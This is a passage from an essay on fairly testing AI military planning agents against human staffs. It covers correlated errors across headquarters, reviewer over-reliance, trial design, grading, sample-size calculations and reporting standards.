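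It is easier to compare AI with humans at driving than at planning. A serious crash is hard to miss, while a bad plan may succeed and attract no attention. Waymo has also driven so many miles that its cars would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries at the human rate, and they had about three. No army writes enough plans to measure rare disasters this way. Military staffs also face an enemy who is trying to deceive them, and drivers seldom do.

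### Is matching people enough?

An agent can help a staff even if it misses more than the staff does. Suppose a staff working alone misses 15 percent of the items a sound plan needs, and an agent misses 40 percent. If the misses are independent and the staff still does its own full analysis, both miss only 6 percent of the items (0.15 × 0.4), so the agent's help cuts the staff's omissions by more than half.

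The gain disappears if the officers accept the agent's answer too often without checking the documents. If they do this for a share d of the items, the officers and the agent together miss 0.4 × (d + (1 − d) × 0.15) of the items. Once d passes about a quarter, they miss more than the officers would alone.

An agent that works without a human staff may need a lower error rate than a staff has, partly because many headquarters could be using the same model. Suppose fifty battalions face similar bridges on the same night, and each has a 15 percent chance of overlooking the demolition charges. If the battalions have human staffs that err independently, seven or eight will overlook the charges on average, and the chance that more than twenty will is less than one in a thousand. If all fifty use one model that either catches the charges for every battalion or misses them for every battalion, the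 average is the same, but there is a 15 percent chance that every battalion overlooks them. A deception that fooled the model once could also work against all fifty.

Human staffs' errors are not fully independent either, because staffs learn from the same manuals and schools. A shared error in software is also easier to fix. One correction reaches fifty headquarters, whereas observers have described similar faults in human staffs for decades.

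Buying models from several companies might spread the risk, though possibly less than buyers hope. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that the mix of omissions and other failures barely changed between models, and that every model did worst on inferences. Models with similar failure rates may still miss different items. Someone could check this by using the released verdicts to count the requirements that all twenty models missed.

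An agent's greater output is another reason to require it to do better than a human staff. Suppose one plan in ten is bad, whoever wrote it, and an officer has an hour for reviews. If a staff submits three plans, the officer spends 20 minutes on each and catches 80 percent of the bad ones. If an agent submits thirty, the officer has two minutes for each and catches 20 percent. (These catch rates are invented.) About 2 percent of the staff's surviving plans are then bad, compared with 8 percent of the agent's. To match the staff's 2 percent with two-minute reviews, the agent would have to write bad plans less than 3 percent of the time. The agent could submit only three plans, but then it would choose which ones the officer never sees.

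A commander can hold officers responsible for their plans by asking whoever wrote an order to explain it, and by retraining or removing officers who keep making mistakes. But human planning has not always worked this way. The reviewers of the Iran rescue found no culpable neglect, although Odom wanted resignations. Before the embassy bombing, nobody had the job of confirming the building's location.

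An agent could still make it harder to hold anyone responsible, because the officer who signs the order would be answering for analysis done by somebody else's software. An article in War on the Rocks argues that reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed is a different task from building one. It cites work by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology on how little protection a human reviewer provides when the software's design encourages the reviewer to defer to it. The article therefore proposes cutting the people who produce information and keeping those who coordinate it and answer for it.

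That plan has a gap, since officers learn to judge estimates partly by writing them. Weist and Kepley, in Small Wars Journal, acknowledge that junior officers could lose the skill, but reply that human oversight, and training in how to instruct the agents, directly mitigate the risk. Their trial, one afternoon of mission analysis, could not have tested this. A lower error rate would not settle who is to blame for errors. The officer who signs needs enough time, and the original documents, to be able to disagree.

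The fair test of an AI planning agent is how many bad plans reach the companies after review, and how likely it is that many headquarters will fail together. Supporters of AI planning can argue that demanding perfection keeps a worse human process in place. If 64 percent of human plans are unsatisfactory and an agent would reduce that to 50 percent, keeping the human process means 14 more bad plans in every hundred. This is a strong argument against using doctrine as a pass mark, which human staffs would fail too. It does not show that matching the average human score is enough, because that score leaves out the shared errors and hurried reviews that come with using the agent.

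The reply also leaves out alternatives other than the current staff. An army can train its staffs, or give them the agent as an assistant while they still do their own analysis.

### Designing a fair trial

Comparisons between people and software often leave out basic facts about the people. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) found well-known language tests with published human scores but no information on how many people took part, how they were recruited or how much they differed. One claim that software had beaten people at classifying images relied on a single human annotator. The researchers recommend designing the test around the differences between people and software, giving both the same trials, and following standard practice in psychology experiments, such as running a pilot.

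For planning, the trial could use battalion problems with a four-hour limit, because a joint mission analysis like those in MA-Bench takes a team a week or more. The staff and the agent would receive the same unedited packet at the same time. Any work programmers did on that packet would count against the agent's four hours, but general preparation would not, just as officers' schooling does not count against the staff's.

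Cowley and colleagues warn that a test can understate people's ability by making them remember too much, which may have happened to the DASH crews. The staff should therefore be able to search the packet as freely as the agent can. If the real job is tiring, some staffs should plan rested and others after a night's work, to measure the effect of fatigue.

The organisers should draw the staffs at random from units, because volunteers may be unusually keen or skilled. They should keep members of the research team out of the trial, as Cowley and colleagues advise, and record each staff's experience, how long it has worked together and how much its officers have slept. If staffs plan both with and without AI, half should start with it and half without, and each staff should use a different packet the second time, so that the effect of practice can be separated from the effect of the tool.

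The answer key could follow the rules that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues set for MA-Bench. Each item makes one claim that a grader can mark yes or no from the plan's text, cites doctrine or the packet, and does not repeat another item. Two groups of experts should write separate lists for each packet to show how much the answer key depends on who wrote it. After the trial, the experts could add any valid item that a staff or agent found but both lists missed, so that staffs and agents get credit for those items.

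At least three officers should grade each plan, because the MA-Bench planners agreed only moderately with each other. The organisers should put all the plans into one format, remove the names, and ask the graders to guess who wrote each plan. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

A model can take over some of the grading once the organisers have checked it. MA-Bench required a judge to agree with the experts' majority at least as well as the experts agreed with one another, and to identify failures accurately. Only GPT-5.6 passed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did not. A model or person working from a list will miss any invented detail that the list's writers did not foresee, so a separate group of officers should read a sample of plans against the packet.

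Omissions and wrong moves should be scored separately, because a dangerous plan can still get a good combined score. MA-Bench says partial credit must not offset its worst mistakes, but in its formula, credit for one critically important item exactly cancels one such mistake. The trial should report the share of required items missed, the number of wrong moves per plan, and the share of plans with at least one critical mistake. It should also report whether each plan could work as a whole, since a plan that includes every required item can still get the force there too late.

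Each side should do some single steps from correct inputs and some complete runs, from receiving an order to issuing one. If an agent succeeds at each of seven steps 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, 48 percent of its complete plans should be free of errors (0.9^7). A higher result in the complete runs would suggest that it catches some of its own mistakes, and a lower one that it does worse when it builds on them. The organisers could measure this directly by planting a known error in the mission analysis given to each side and counting how often each corrects it in the war game or the order. Changing the enemy's position halfway through would test whether either side returns to an earlier step.

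### How many plans

Chance alone can produce a gap between two small groups of plans, so the trial needs enough plans to distinguish a real difference from luck. The usual target is an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference (80 percent power), using a test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of workable plans on each side, the number of plans needed per side is approximately

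n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate, (1.96 + 0.84)². With 48 percent for the people, as in DASH, and 60 percent for an agent, n = 7.85 × (0.2496 + 0.24) ÷ 0.0144, or about 270. The table applies the formula to other agents and then doubles the result, for a reason explained below it.

| Agent's true share of workable plans | Plans per side, all independent | Plans per side, six from each staff |
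|---|---|---|
| 54% | 1,090 | 2,180 |
| 60% | 270 | 540 |
| 70% | 75 | 150 |
| 97% | 10 | 20 |

Detecting a gap as large as the one in DASH takes very few plans, although the formula is only rough for samples this small. Sample size was therefore not the main weakness of that experiment, and more plans would not have made the problems more familiar to the crews.

Plans from one staff resemble one another because the same officers make the same kinds of mistake. If each staff writes m plans, the number of plans needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where ρ measures how alike a staff's plans are, from 0 (no more alike than plans from different staffs) to 1 (all succeed or all fail). With six plans per staff and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2, so the study would need 540 plans from 90 staffs, rather than the 270 plans from 45 staffs that would be enough if the plans were independent. With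 six officers in each staff and two plans a day, the study would take 540 officers three days.

The agent's plans also resemble one another when it plans the same problem repeatedly. If it wrote 270 plans for ten packets, 27 for each, the same formula with a ρ of 0.2 gives a factor of 6.2, so the plans would provide about as much information as 44 independent ones. The organisers therefore need many packets, which are slow to write. Having both sides plan every packet helps, because a hard packet lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels out when they are compared.

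Agents can also write more plans than people at little cost. With four agent plans for every human one, the trial would need about 170 human plans instead of 270, before any allowance for similarity among plans. But graders would have to grade about 850 plans in total instead of 540.

Scoring the share of items missed takes fewer plans than scoring each plan as workable or not. If that share has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across plans, about 63 independent plans per side would be enough to detect a five-point difference in the average.

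Claiming that an agent is as good as people takes more care than claiming that it is better. A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. To show that an agent is no worse than people, the organisers have to say beforehand how much worse would be acceptable. If both sides truly score 48 percent, the trial needs about 270 plans per side to rule out an agent that is 12 points worse, and about 1,570 to rule out one that is five points worse. The Air Force said in 2025 that machine errors were "on par" with human error, but it has not published the numbers of plans that would support that claim.

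Rare, critical mistakes are the hardest to test for. To be 95 percent confident that an agent makes a critical mistake in fewer than 1 percent of its plans, the organisers would need 299 independent plans with none (0.99^299 is just under 0.05).

### Publishing the results

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers who publish a human baseline to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how the organisers recruited them, what resources they had, how they scored, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and give another reference point. MA-Bench explains why it has no human briefs. The Air Force has not published the number of people in the September DASH round or the scores of the weaker tools.

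Before the trial starts, the organisers should commit to reporting every result, including those where tools do badly or staffs do well. Otherwise a vendor can report only the figures it likes. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page, offers "real-world results" from Thunderforge in an eBook that readers get by giving their name and employer.

Publishing every packet would let outsiders check the grading, but the packets would then no longer work as a test, as with MA-Bench. The organisers could publish half and test the next generation of models on the other half, for which they would already have human scores.
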